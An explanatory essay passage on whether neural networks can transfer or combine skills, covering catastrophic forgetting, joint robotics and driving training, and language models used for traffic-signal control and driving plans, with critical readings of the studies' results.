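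A driving network with that middle layer frozen might still learn to drive, since the new layers around it could adapt. Lu and colleagues' results with random transformers suggest that a frozen layer of random weights might serve nearly as well. If engineers fine-tuned the layer instead, training might be faster because the weights would already be a suitable size, but in such a shallow network, good random starting weights should provide most of that speedup. There may also be a little generic computation to reuse, such as comparing two quantities, since a driver has to compare the gap ahead with the distance needed to stop. But a new network can learn comparisons easily, and none of these possible benefits comes from knowledge about traffic.

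Reprogramming looks even less promising. A 299-pixel image can hold a small picture with a frame around it, but the controller's 16 inputs are too few for a camera image alone. Englert and Lazić's guarantee for random networks would not apply even to a new task with a handful of inputs, because each of the controller's hidden layers has 64 units, four times the number of inputs.

Engineers could test whether what the controller learned at the junction helps with driving by training several copies of the same driving network. Some would start with the controller's middle layer, some with random weights of the same average and spread, and some with ordinary random weights, with the learning rate tuned separately for each group. If the controller's layer did better than the matched random weights over many runs, something it had learned at the junction would have carried over. Doing better than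 ordinary random weights would not be enough to show this, because the advantage might come only from the scale of the controller's weights.

If the traffic-light controller works from camera pictures, its first layers would probably detect edges and colours, and a driving network could reuse them almost unchanged. However, engineers could get the same edge detectors from a network trained on pictures unrelated to traffic, such as photos of animals. Later layers that respond to vehicles might help too, although a camera on a pole records cars from a different angle than a camera on a car.

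## Can one network learn both jobs?

One network can certainly do both jobs. Engineers could combine the signal controller (5,508 parameters) and the driver that uses an image encoder (38,292 parameters) in one network and set every connection between them to zero. It would run the lights when it received queue counts and drive when it received pictures. The two halves would still work as separate networks, so nothing would transfer between them. It is harder to find out whether two jobs can share weights without one ruining the other, and whether sharing improves either job. The answers depend on whether the network learns the jobs one after the other or together.

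### One job after the other

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of an earlier skill when a network trains on a new one. It can happen even in a network with two weights, whose output is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. In task A, both inputs are 1 and the right answer is 2, and training has settled on weights of 1 and 1. In task B, the inputs are 1 and 0 and the right answer is 3. The second weight has no effect on task B, because its input is 0, so training on B changes only $w_1$, from 1 to 3. The network now outputs 4 on task A instead of 2.

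The network forgot because nothing in task B's loss pushed the second weight down. It had enough capacity for both tasks, since weights of 3 and −1 would have solved them. Training that alternates between the two examples does find these weights.

In a larger network, a small training step on task B changes the loss on task A by roughly

$$\Delta L_A \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_A \cdot \nabla L_B$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and each gradient $\nabla L$ lists how fast a task's loss rises as each weight grows. If the gradients mostly agree, practising B improves A as well. If they conflict, A gets worse. Once the network has learned A well, $\nabla L_A$ is close to zero, so the first steps on B do almost no harm, and the damage builds up as the weights move further away. In the two-weight network, the squared error on A is only 0.04 when $w_1$ has reached 1.2, but 4 when it has reached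 3.

The same thing would happen to the traffic-light controller. Suppose engineers removed its input and output layers, fine-tuned the middle layer for driving, and later put the old layers back. The middle layer would no longer produce the values the old output layer was trained to use. If the engineers only wanted the controller back, they could load a saved copy of the original weights, so forgetting is a problem mainly when a single network has to keep both abilities.

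Developers of driving systems often want one network to do both jobs, because they start from a general-purpose model whose broader knowledge might help on the road. One such model answered 29.2 per cent of test questions correctly before it learned to drive, and only 7.0 per cent after training on driving alone. When its developers added similar questions to the training data, it reached 60.2 per cent. That gain reflects practice for the test as well as recovered knowledge. The earlier fall may also overstate how much the model had lost, because it may have kept some of the knowledge but stopped giving answers in the expected form.

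Long sequences of tasks cause a different problem, called loss of plasticity, in which a network becomes worse at learning anything new. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on thousands of tasks in a row, each of which was to distinguish two categories of ImageNet photographs. The networks eventually learned new tasks no better than a shallow network would. One cause is that some units come to produce zero for every input. No gradient flows back through such a unit, so training cannot reactivate it. Dohare and colleagues preserved their networks' ability to learn by continually resetting a small fraction of little-used units to random weights, and concluded that gradient descent needs a random component of this kind.

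That conclusion may be too strong. In *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024) found several independent causes of plasticity loss. They largely prevented it on various artificial tasks by combining normalisation layers with continually pulling the weights towards zero. In any case, a network that learns to drive after learning to run traffic lights faces only two tasks rather than thousands, so forgetting is the more immediate concern.

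### When the first job gets in the way

Earlier training can also make the new job harder to learn. This may have happened when He and colleagues trained a simulated arm on a pick-and-place task with an obstacle. The arm scored 57 per cent after reaching practice and 67 per cent from scratch. Each version had only three runs, with widely spread results, so the 10-point difference has a standard error of about 19 points and three more runs could easily reverse it. The evidence that transfer helped is much stronger for sliding an object past the obstacle, where the arm scored 95 per cent after reaching practice and 73 per cent from scratch, a difference with a standard error of about 5 points.

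Other results in the same study make the harm to pick-and-place more believable. He and colleagues also trained the arm with a redesigned reward that gave separate credit for approaching, grasping and moving the object. With this reward and the obstacle present, the version trained from scratch reached 70 per cent success after about 550,000 to 600,000 steps, while the version with earlier training needed about 750,000 to 850,000. Without the obstacle, the from-scratch version reached 90 per cent after about 200,000 steps, and the other needed about 250,000 to 300,000. Their suggestion that reaching practice steers the arm into the obstacle cannot explain the delay when there was no obstacle.

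Whether transfer helped also depended on the source task. An arm that had practised only reaching learned to slide an object past the obstacle more slowly than one trained from scratch. An arm that had practised reaching and then pushing learned much faster. Replacing pushing with pick-and-place also helped, but less. He and colleagues think pushing prepares the arm better because both pushing and sliding move an object across a flat surface.

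*Combining Trained Models in Reinforcement Learning* (Patil and Ghofrani, 2026) found a similar pattern across 15 published experiments selected from 570 records. Reuse mostly helped when the old and new tasks shared a lot of structure, or when the method could limit the old policy's influence. One method learns when to stop reusing the old policy, and another reuses it less where its predictions are uncertain. The evidence is weak because one person did all the screening and few of the studies gave the network trained from scratch equal computation. Researchers also tend to publish methods that worked, so the review probably makes reuse look more reliable than it is.

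### Protecting the old job

The surest way to prevent forgetting is to keep the old weights fixed. In *Progressive Neural Networks* (2016), Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues trained one column of layers on the first task, froze it, and added a new column for the next task. The new column also receives the frozen column's outputs, so it can use old features without changing them. Performance on the old task stays exactly the same, but the network grows with every task, and something has to select the right column.

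A cheaper method adds a small correction to each frozen weight matrix. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, replaced a matrix $W$ with

$$W' = W + BA$$

and trained only $B$ and $A$, which are long and thin. The matrix between the traffic-light controller's hidden layers has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights. If $B$ is 64 by 4 and $A$ is 4 by 64, the correction has only 512. Engineers can switch it off to get the old network back, but while it is on, the network may still do the old job badly.

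Replay mixes examples from the old task into training on the new one, so gradients from both tasks keep updating the weights. It requires the old data, which are easy to get from a traffic simulator but may be impossible to obtain when another company trained the original model. Developers can also store some knowledge outside the weights. *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), notes that a robot's memory can keep records or skills without changing its weights, and that any updated weights need testing before release.

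### Both jobs together

Training a network on both jobs from the start lets each job shape the shared weights before the other has fixed them. To measure whether this helps, researchers have to separate the effect of the second job from the effect of more training data. Suppose a network trained only to drive sees 100,000 driving examples, and a joint network sees the same 100,000 plus 100,000 from robotics. If the joint network drives better, the reason could be the content of the robotics data or the longer training. If it instead sees 50,000 of each, it may drive worse only because it has seen half as much driving.

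*A Generalist Agent*, published in 2022 by Reed, Żołna and colleagues at DeepMind, describes Gato, a network that performs many tasks with one set of weights. Gato converted images, text, button presses and joint movements into a common sequence of tokens, so the same network could play Atari games, caption pictures, chat, and stack blocks with a real robot arm. It scored at least half as well as an expert on more than 450 of 604 control tasks. Much of its training data came from specialist networks that had already learned those tasks, so the results show that one network can absorb many skills, but not that it learns them better than specialists do.

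*Open X-Embodiment* (2023) pooled recordings from 22 types of robot to test whether sharing data helps. Its RT-1-X model trained on data from several of them. In four of five settings with little data, it beat the method originally used by the laboratory that collected the data. Where data were plentiful, it did not beat a network of the same design trained only on data from the robot being tested. The researchers took this as a sign that RT-1-X was too small to absorb all the data, and a far larger model did better in those settings. Many of the laboratories' original methods also used different network designs, so the small-data comparisons do not isolate the effect of sharing data.

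In *Pushing the Limits of Cross-Embodiment Learning for Manipulation and Navigation* (2024), Yang, Glossop and colleagues trained one policy to do jobs that look less alike. It controlled robot arms, wheeled and four-legged robots, and small drones. In every job, the robot had to move until its camera's view matched a picture of the goal. Adding navigation data made arms with a camera on the wrist better at handling objects. The two jobs are similar in that a wrist camera approaches a cup in much the same way as a camera on a moving robot approaches a doorway.

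### A robot that folds shirts without folding data

The most detailed recent evidence comes from π0.7, a vision-language-action model with about five billion parameters. The robotics company Physical Intelligence built the model and ran all the tests. It trained the model on recordings from many robots, including failed attempts, as well as videos of people and images and text from the web (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026, *π0.7*).

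Such a mixture can easily make a model worse. If some operators fold a shirt sleeves first and others fold it in half first, a network that averages their movements may do neither. Ai and colleagues therefore labelled the recordings with their speed, a quality score from 1 to 5, and whether the robot was making a mistake. When they run the robot, they ask for a fast attempt of quality 5 without mistakes. To test the labels on laundry folding, they trained four models with labels and four without, using the best 30, 50 or 80 per cent of the recordings or all of them. The labelled models kept improving as worse recordings were added, while the unlabelled ones could get worse. How much joint training helps therefore depends partly on whether the network can distinguish its sources.

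A single π0.7 model roughly matched the company's earlier specialist models at making espresso, assembling boxes and folding laundry. But its training data included recordings of attempts by earlier models, some of them specialists, and a version trained without them did significantly worse. As with Gato, part of its skill came from networks trained for single jobs.

In the most direct tests of transfer, a robot had to do tasks for which the company had collected data only on other robots. The large robot in these tests has UR5e industrial arms, which are longer and much heavier than the small robot's.

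| Task | Robots that supplied data for the task | Robot in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | Several types | Small, two arms | π0.7 and two older versions all did well |
| Putting a bag in a backpack, organising plastic containers | Large, two arms | Small, two arms | π0.7 and π0.6 did well, π0.5 much worse |
| Bagging a shirt | Small, two arms | Large, one arm | π0.7 did much better than both older versions |
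| Folding towels and shirts | Small, two arms | Large, two arms | π0.7 succeeded, more often with goal pictures |

The goal pictures come from a second network, which has 14 billion parameters and draws what the cameras should see a few seconds later. Using these pictures, π0.7 folded shirts successfully in 80 per cent of attempts on the large robot. Ten of the company's most experienced operators, controlling the same robot remotely, managed 80.6 per cent. They had used the small robot extensively but had never folded a shirt with the large one, and each made three attempts without practice.

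The match is less exact than it looks from the two percentages. The human figure is based on about 30 attempts, so its standard error alone is around seven percentage points. The operators also got slightly further through the task on average, at 90.9 per cent against 85.6, and they would presumably have improved with practice.

π0.7 did more than replay movements from the small robot. Operators of the small robot tilt the gripper to pin the cloth against the table, whereas π0.7 gripped it from directly above on the large one, which suits the position of those arms better. When bagging a shirt, the small robot needs one arm to hold the bag open, and π0.7 found a way to do it with a single long arm.

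π0.7's training data already included the large robot, however, because the company had used it to collect the data for the backpack and container tasks. The data also included shirt folding, but not on this robot. The result is strong evidence that a network can recombine what it was trained on, but much weaker evidence that it can do a job whose parts are all missing from the training data.

Performance also fell as tasks became less familiar. Ai and colleagues report success rates often above 90 per cent on tasks in the training data, and between 60 and 80 per cent on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot. π0.7 could do some short new tasks on request, such as pressing down the plunger of a coffee maker or wiping a pair of headphones. It could not cook a sweet potato in an air fryer without further guidance, so a person had to give it instructions such as "open the air fryer". For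 five tasks, the company used the recorded instructions to train a second model, which replaced the person with about the same success.

The air fryer task may not have been new to the network. The company had not deliberately collected robot data for the air fryer, but similar appliances appeared in the videos of people and in outside datasets. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that related skills may appear elsewhere in the data under other labels.

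One of their experiments separates the variety of the data from its amount. They trained one version without the 20 per cent of robot data that covered the most varied tasks, and another without a random 20 per cent. Both had the same amount of data, but the first did much worse on new short tasks. For those tasks at least, π0.7's success depends on more than the amount of data.

### The work left on a new robot

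The success rate for folding the shirt does not measure how much work people did to prepare the robot. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (Domae, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "embodiment gap" for the difference between what robots can share and what a particular robot can carry out. Someone may still have to connect a general plan to skills the robot has, match the model's outputs to the robot's controls, get its grip and force right, and make sure it can stop safely and recover after a mistake.

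Some of this work is visible in π0.7. The small robot runs at 50 control steps per second and the large one at 20, so a 50-step plan lasts one second on the small robot and two and a half seconds on the large one. A conventional controller on each robot turns the planned joint positions into motor commands. All the robots also have similar two-fingered grippers, a front camera and a camera on each wrist. The shared camera layout avoids much of the difficulty that unfamiliar camera rigs cause for driving models.

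Three of the researchers behind the survey sorted 21 systems or groups of methods by the stage where most of the work remains when they are moved to another robot. They placed none under safe stopping and recovery. Domae and colleagues conclude that the field has not yet made recovery a central research target, and stress that the empty category does not mean the problem is solved. The sorting involved a lot of judgement, and all three agreed on the stage for only 10 of the 21. Each entry could also have only one main stage, so the result may hide safety work in some of them. Neglecting recovery would be a serious omission for a driving system, because a car that makes a mistake at speed cannot wait for an engineer to reset it.

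### Robotics and driving in one model

Few models combine driving with a clearly different job. One is MiMo-Embodied, a seven-billion-parameter model that the electronics company Xiaomi released in November 2025. The Xiaomi Embodied Intelligence Team (2025) trained it on both robotics and driving, and claims in *MiMo-Embodied* that the two fields strongly reinforce each other.

Most of the tests for this claim involve answering questions about pictures and videos. In robotics, the model may have to point to the handle of a spoon or choose the next step in a household task. In driving, it may have to predict whether a pedestrian will cross or explain why a car should slow down. The team also fine-tuned the model to plan paths for cars, but left models that directly control robots and cars to future work. MiMo-Embodied therefore tests whether one network can learn to understand both kinds of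 scene, which is only part of doing both jobs.

To find out what each part of the training contributes, the team compared several versions that started from the same general-purpose model. The scores are averages over 17 robotics tests and 12 driving tests.

| Training | Robotics | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 47.7 | 32.7 |
| Robotics only | 57.4 | 32.3 |
| Driving only | 44.5 | 57.4 |
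| Both, mixed together | 59.2 | 55.2 |
| Both, in four stages | 63.7 | 63.4 |

Learning one field did not help with the other. Robotics training barely changed the driving score, although the team describes that version as strong in both fields. Driving training lowered the robotics score by 3.2 points. Almost all of that drop came from tests of where and how to handle objects, on which the score fell from 38.7 to 26.3. This looks like forgetting, because the model did better on those tests before it was trained on driving.

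Mixing the two fields raised the robotics score by 1.8 points compared with robotics training alone, but lowered the driving score by 2.2 points compared with driving training alone. More than half of the robotics gain came from the three tests of task planning. The team kept the amount of training about equal, measured by the number of output tokens that counted towards the loss, so the mixed version was presumably trained on less material from each field than the corresponding specialist. That makes the robotics gain more impressive. It also makes the drop in driving harder to interpret, because the cause could be interference from robotics or just less driving data.

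The team bases its claim of mutual benefit on the last row, where both scores are well above those of the specialists. That version learned robotics first, and then driving with the earlier data still in the mix, which is a form of replay. It was then trained on worked examples of step-by-step reasoning, and finally by reinforcement learning. Neither specialist went through the last two stages, which might have improved them just as much. The comparison shows that the full procedure works better than mixing the data alone, but not that robotics made the model better at driving.

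Two more models would help settle the question. One would go through all the stages with only robotics data and the other with only driving data, each with as much total training as MiMo-Embodied. If MiMo-Embodied still beat both, the benefit would have to come from combining the fields.

Joint training would probably achieve less for traffic lights and cars than for robotics and driving. Robotics and driving both involve working out where things are from pictures, yet mixing them moved the scores by only about two points in either direction. A signal controller that works from queue counts doesn't use pictures. One network could learn both signal control and driving, but there is little reason to expect it to do either better than two separate networks would.

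## Can a general-purpose model both control traffic and drive?

A general-purpose model is a large network that developers pretrain on a broad mix of text, images or both, and then prompt or fine-tune for many tasks. OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude are examples. Their interface is also fixed, but it can handle many kinds of information because they take in text and usually pictures, and produce text. Queue counts and phase names are easy to write as text, and a planned path can be written as a list of coordinates. Engineers can therefore give such a model either job without replacing any layers.

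Having the right inputs and outputs for a task is little evidence that a model can do it, as the example of the car that someone turned round shows, and the model's training matters more. A language model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of documents, which covers both driving and traffic engineering, and models that accept pictures also train on street scenes. The argument from the traffic-light case relies on the premise that training fits the weights to one task, which is false for these models.

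### How the input selects the task

In-context learning means adapting to a task from instructions or examples in the input, without changing the model's weights. Suppose the input gives the queue lengths at a junction and the direction that goes first, in the lines "north 9, east 2: north" and "north 1, east 6: east", and then ends with the unfinished line "north 3, east 8:". A capable language model will continue with "east". If someone swaps the answers in the first two lines, so that the shorter queue goes first, it will continue with "north".

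The network computes

$$y = f_\theta(p, x)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $p$ for the prompt and $x$ for the situation. Each prompt turns the same frozen network into a different function of $x$. In the theory of domain adaptation, no single function can do well on two tasks that have the same queues and opposite answers, but this holds only for functions that receive nothing except the queues. Once the prompt is part of the input, the two cases are no longer identical, and one function can get both right.

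Pretraining encourages this ability because earlier text often determines how later text continues. If a document pairs cities with their countries, a model that uses the pattern in the first few lines predicts the next line better than one that doesn't. A prompt adapts a language model much as the coloured frame adapted Elsayed and colleagues' image classifiers, but a person can write a prompt in minutes. The adaptation lasts only while the prompt is present, because the weights don't change.

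### A junction and a motorway as prompts

*OracleTSC* (Jacob, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes the prompt used for a simulated junction in Hangzhou. The prompt describes a junction with four arms, each with one lane for straight-on traffic and one for left turns. The model can choose from eight phases, and its choice will last 10 seconds. The prompt also lists the traffic that each phase would release. In the printed example, the phase for straight-on traffic from east and west has 17 vehicles queuing in the eastern lane, with 1 more approaching in the nearest part of the lane, 5 in the middle and 17 in the farthest part. The western lane has 3 vehicles queuing, with 2, 7 and 20 approaching in the same three parts. The model must analyse the situation step by step and finish with the code of one phase, between markers that let a simple program find it.

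The road scene comes from *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026). The model receives a picture from the front camera and the car's positions over the last four seconds, in metres relative to where it is now. The car moved 6.16 metres in the last fifth of a second, so it is travelling at about 111 kilometres per hour. The driving instruction is "use right lane". The model has to describe the scene, then choose one of five acceleration commands and one of five steering commands for the next three seconds, and again for the two seconds after that, giving reasons for its choices. It then writes 25 pairs of coordinates, one for each fifth of a second. In the printed example, the car keeps its speed, steers slightly right to change lanes, and then steers slightly left to centre itself.

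Both prompts rely on other software to supply the input and carry out the answers. A simulator counts the vehicles for the traffic control prompt, and other programs turn the model's answers into a change of lights or a movement of the wheel. This software only converts information from one form to another. The general-purpose model decides when to brake, whereas the small signal controller could have driven only with a translator that made that decision for it.

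### Language models at the lights

Jacob and colleagues used Llama 3, an open language model from Meta, in its version with 8 billion parameters. They froze its original weights and trained LoRA adapters, the small corrections to weight matrices described earlier, by reinforcement learning on a single junction. The reward for each decision was

$$R = (q_{t-1} - q_t) - H + b$$

where $q$ is the average number of standing vehicles, $H$ is a threshold, and $b$ is a bonus for consistency. The threshold was 3 for Llama in Hangzhou. To compute the bonus, the training program generated eight answers to the same prompt. It awarded one point if the chosen phase was the most common answer and the queue had fallen by more than the threshold. If the queue falls by 4 and the answers agree, the reward is 4 − 3 + 1 = 2. If it falls by only 2, the reward is −1, although traffic has improved.

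The threshold is there because most phases shorten the queues a little, so a model could otherwise earn reward without clearing them. Training on the change in queue length alone cut the average travel time in Hangzhou from 595 to 391 seconds. Adding the threshold and the bonus cut it to 147 seconds.

Jacob and colleagues then tested each model on a junction it had not been trained on. The junction in Cologne has four phases instead of eight and allows U-turns. Because the interface is text, switching junctions takes a new description rather than a new output layer. The figures are average travel times in seconds. PressLight is a specialised network trained for each junction.

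| Controller | Hangzhou | Cologne |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed timings, 30 seconds per phase | 552.7 | 157.0 |
| Max-pressure | 303.8 | 58.3 |
| PressLight | 105.7 | 51.8 |
| Llama, unmodified | 594.9 | 74.0 |
| Llama, fine-tuned on the other junction | 517.5 | 61.3 |
| Llama, fine-tuned on the same junction | 146.9 | 52.9 |

The unmodified Llama had no training in signal control beyond whatever its pretraining text contained, yet it cut travel time in Cologne to half of what it was under fixed timings. In Hangzhou it did worse than fixed timings. Fine-tuning in Hangzhou gave about 60 per cent of the improvement in Cologne that training in Cologne achieved. Fine-tuning in Cologne gave only 17 per cent of the improvement in Hangzhou that training there achieved, and the queues hardly got shorter. The paper's abstract mentions only the better of these two transfers. Neither transferred model beat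 max-pressure, a rule that needs no training.

The specialised network still performed clearly better in Hangzhou and slightly better in Cologne. Jacob and colleagues do not claim that their model outperforms such controllers, and present its written explanations as its advantage. They report the best saved version of each model, chosen by the queues it produced in a test run, which may somewhat overstate the fine-tuned models' performance.

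*ReasonLight* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives general-purpose models a smaller role. An ordinary signal controller, trained on routine traffic by reinforcement learning, proposes a phase at each step. It receives only traffic flow and similar measurements, so it cannot distinguish an ambulance from a van. An unmodified vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, then describes the images from the junction's cameras. An unmodified language model, Qwen3, checks the proposal against this description, the sensor data and the traffic rules, and either keeps it or replaces it with another permitted phase. If Qwen3's answer is still invalid after several attempts, the lights follow the original proposal.

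Tests of the system simulated a junction in Hong Kong and one in Massy, France, with emergency vehicles that had not appeared in the controller's training. The table gives average waiting times in seconds. UniTSA is another specialised controller without cameras.

| Controller | Hong Kong, emergency | Hong Kong, ordinary | Massy, emergency | Massy, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained controller alone | 13.22 | 11.51 | 12.27 | 10.77 |
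| UniTSA | 5.17 | 10.29 | 9.81 | 10.91 |
| Vision-language model alone | 5.86 | 17.62 | 3.52 | 18.25 |
| ReasonLight | 1.50 | 12.73 | 2.53 | 12.93 |

In Hong Kong, emergency vehicles waited 88.7 per cent less than with the trained controller alone. Ordinary vehicles waited 11 per cent longer there and 20 per cent longer in Massy. The 88.7 per cent reduction is so large partly because the trained controller was unusually bad for emergency vehicles in Hong Kong. Compared with UniTSA, the reduction is 71 per cent. The vision-language model alone was good at helping ambulances but poor at everything else, which suggests that the specialist and the general-purpose model contribute different things.

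The difference was even clearer when Pang and colleagues closed one approach for 50 seconds. The trained controller could detect the growing queue but not the barrier, so it might keep giving a green light to vehicles that could not move. With the general-purpose models, the average wait fell from 20.5 to 16.7 seconds.

Some of this competence came from the instructions people wrote in the prompt. When the prompt covered only the format of the answer, emergency vehicles in Hong Kong waited 11.33 seconds, not much less than with the controller alone. Adding guidelines about priorities, such as serving emergency vehicles and avoiding blocked routes, reduced the wait to 4.67 seconds. Adding instructions to compare the options step by step reduced it further, to 1.50 seconds. The models could recognise an ambulance without extra training, but they used this knowledge well only when people told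 them what to prioritise.

### Language models at the wheel

*EMMA* (2024) describes a driving model built on Gemini. Its developers rewrote driving tasks as questions about camera images, and the model gives every answer as plain text, including planned paths, the positions of other road users and the layout of the road. Switching tasks therefore means changing the question rather than the output layer. One model trained on several of these tasks together matched or beat separate models for each. However, EMMA is a version of Gemini trained on driving tasks, not the unmodified model. All its tasks are also parts of driving, so it covers a narrower range of tasks than MiMo-Embodied, which handles both driving and robotics.

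Wagner and colleagues' test, KITScenes LongTail, allows a comparison with models that had no such training. It has 1,000 nine-second recordings from south-west Germany, of which 400 are reserved for testing. The recordings include roadworks, accidents, snow, driving at night, and overtaking at more than 100 kilometres per hour. The model plans the next five seconds of driving, and a program scores the plan from 0 to 10 by comparing it with three reference paths for the scene.

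A path like the expert driver's is worth 10 points. The right manoeuvre at the wrong speed is worth 7, a reasonable path that ignores the instruction 4, leaving the road 1, and crashing 0. Jerky or winding paths lose up to 2 points. For the first three categories, the program multiplies the points by the plan's similarity, from 0 to 1, to the closest reference path. A smooth plan that is 75 per cent similar to the wrong-speed path therefore scores 0.75 × 7 = 5.25. A plan that resembles none of the reference paths scores 3.5, minus any penalty for being jerky or winding.

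Azevedo and colleagues used this test on their model for drawing overhead maps. They started from Qwen 3.5, a general-purpose model with two billion parameters, and trained only LoRA adapters and the map module on two driving datasets, neither from KITScenes. UniAD, a specialised driving network, was also trained on data from outside KITScenes.

| Model | Driving training | Average score |
|---|---|---|
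| UniAD | Specialised network, other driving data | 3.24 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | None beyond its general training | 4.61 |
| Qwen 3.5 | Fine-tuned on other driving data | 4.62 |
| Qwen 3.5 | The same, with the map task | 5.15 |

Azevedo and colleagues conclude that driving well requires specialised data. Their table only partly supports this, because without the map task their fine-tuned model only matched Gemini. Fine-tuning did clearly let a small model match one of Google's largest.

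The comparison with UniAD is less fair to the specialist than it looks. UniAD was trained on recordings from Boston and Singapore in which the car rarely exceeds 60 kilometres per hour. According to *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026), which tests it on related German recordings, UniAD plans three seconds ahead and accepts only the commands left, right and straight on. LongTail uses five-second plans and instructions such as overtaking a truck on the right. UniAD is also older than the general-purpose model that beat it, so its loss outside its training conditions is weak evidence of how a specialist with up-to-date training would perform.

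Wagner and colleagues have since tested newer models. Alpamayo 2, which Nvidia built for driving and which writes out its reasoning, scored 5.06. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 4.18, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 4.05 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 3.57, all without driving-specific training. These three received a single front picture, whereas Alpamayo 2 received pictures from all the cameras. Flash and Haiku are also their makers' cheaper models. UniAD scored 3.29 in this version. None of the scores is high. UniAD and Alpamayo 2 both had a median of 3.5, the score for a plan that matches no reference path.

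The test also scores planned paths rather than actual driving. Suppose a model's plans drift 30 centimetres to the right every five seconds. Each plan might still count as similar to the expert's, but a car that followed them for a minute without correction would end up 3.6 metres off course, about the width of a lane. A good driver would notice the drift and steer back. As with the Nvidia recordings, the test cannot show whether the model would do so, because its plans never affect the next picture. Other road users cannot react to the model's choices either.

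A closed-loop test avoids this problem by letting the model's decisions determine what happens next. Wagner and colleagues compared their score with closed-loop results for one driving model in a simulator and found a correlation of 0.59 (1 would be perfect), so the score accounts for roughly a third of the variation in simulated driving. It predicts those results better than simple distance from the expert's path does, but it is far from a substitute for a driving test.

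### One model for both jobs

None of these studies tests one unmodified model on both jobs. Studies in both fields used Qwen models, but different ones, and the one that planned car journeys had been fine-tuned. Llama 3 controlled junctions, but it accepts only text, so it could not have used the camera picture in the road prompt.

An unmodified model that accepts text and pictures could almost certainly attempt both. An unmodified Llama can run a junction, though not very well, and Gemini 3 Pro can plan a path that scores better than a specialised network's. Nothing in either prompt would stop the same copy of Gemini from answering both. To find out how well it would do, researchers would have to run one model with fixed weights on both jobs in closed-loop simulation and compare it with models trained for each. The traffic experiments are already closed-loop, because each choice of signal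 phase changes the queues that follow. The evidence for driving is weaker because the driving scores do not come from closed-loop tests.

Slow responses are a bigger problem for driving than for traffic control. ReasonLight takes about four seconds per decision, which is tolerable at a junction where every green light lasts at least ten seconds. In four seconds, a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels about 56 metres. Engineers can let a fast conventional controller handle steering and braking while the slower model chooses the manoeuvre, or they can use a small fine-tuned model. They could also have the large model write or train a specialised controller. In each case, something other than the unmodified general-purpose model does at least part of the driving.

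General-purpose models are also unreliable in ways that don't show up in an average score. At one junction, Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, a version of Gemini for robots, planned a right turn that matched the expert's perfectly. At another, where it only had to drive straight on, its plan corresponded to a rear-end collision.

The models' written reasoning also often conflicts with the paths they plan. Depending on the model, at least one written command disagreed with the planned path in 50 to 97 per cent of Wagner and colleagues' scenarios. For example, a model might write that it will slow down, then give coordinates for a car at constant speed. The written commands were usually better than the coordinates. When Wagner and colleagues ignored the coordinates and fed the commands to a simple mathematical model of a car, scores rose for eight of the ten models they tested. Claude Haiku 4.5's score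 rose from 3.57 to 3.89. The two exceptions were versions of Alpamayo, which has a component trained specifically to produce paths. Much of a general-purpose model's weakness as a driver therefore seems to lie in turning a sensible decision into precise movement, and specialised training helps most there.

### Games without instructions

A model trained on much of the internet is already familiar with traffic and driving. ARC-AGI-3, a test by the ARC Prize Foundation, instead uses tasks meant to be new to every player. They are abstract, turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal by trying things out. For a model, this is a demanding form of in-context learning. The score depends on how efficiently the player reaches the goal compared with people.

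People can solve these games, but leading models scored below 1 per cent when the foundation released the test in March 2026. That result covers only models available at the time and does not set a limit for all general-purpose models. A high score from a newer model would not settle the question either, because the score alone would not show whether its developers had trained it on similar games.

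The test also leaves out most of what makes driving hard. In a turn-based game, the model has unlimited time to choose each move. It doesn't have to interpret camera images of a wet road at night, anticipate pedestrians stepping out, or control a vehicle whose response depends on its weight and tyres. It can also learn the game's controls by trial and error and lose only a few moves, whereas experimenting with a car's brakes on a motorway could cause a crash.

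## Can a system give itself a skill it was not trained for?

The traffic-light controller cannot turn itself into a driver because it outputs only four phase scores, and none of them collects driving data, starts a training program or changes a weight. This limit is not specific to neural networks, since a conventional max-pressure controller also lacks outputs that do these things.

Engineers could add the missing output by giving the controller a fifth score and connecting it to a computer that trains a driving network whenever that score is the highest. Some pattern of queues would then start the training. But the controller would contribute only a start signal, and the program on the other computer would contain all the knowledge of how to train the driving network.

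To contribute more than that, a system needs outputs that reach the right tools and enough knowledge to use them. A large language model can have both, because programs are text, which it can produce, and its training data include a lot of code. Researchers call a language model an agent when software runs the commands it writes and feeds the results back into its input. They call this software a harness, and two common examples are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

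Most agents still cannot change their own weights because they have no access to them. The developers of GPT and Claude keep the weights on their own servers, and the agent's commands run elsewhere. An agent built on an open model such as Llama could fine-tune a copy of itself and switch to the copy, if it had enough computing power and permission to replace the old files.

### Four ways to get a car driven

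An agent that has to drive a simulated car can look up instructions, write an ordinary program, call an existing driving network or train a new one.

Instructions in the prompt work through in-context learning and are lost with the prompt unless the system stores them. *REINS* (2026) describes a driving planner with a memory of written rules. When no rule fits a scene, a language model proposes one, and the planner checks and saves it without changing the model's weights.

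A program can do the driving without any network. Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *COvolve*, had GPT-5.2 write driving policies in Python for CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. The model proposes several versions, the system tests each one, and the best survives. GPT-5.2 also writes harder and harder environments to expose the policies' weaknesses. Keeping only the newest policy could lose earlier skills, so the system keeps all of them and chooses one at random for each trip, with probabilities

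$$p^* = \arg\max_p \min_j \sum_i p_i m_{ij}$$

where $m_{ij}$ is the success rate of policy $i$ in environment $j$. Suppose one policy succeeds on 90 per cent of trips in light traffic and 30 per cent in heavy traffic, and another on 40 and 80 per cent. Using the first on 40 per cent of trips and the second on the rest gives 60 per cent in both kinds of traffic, while neither policy alone manages more than 40 per cent in its worse one.

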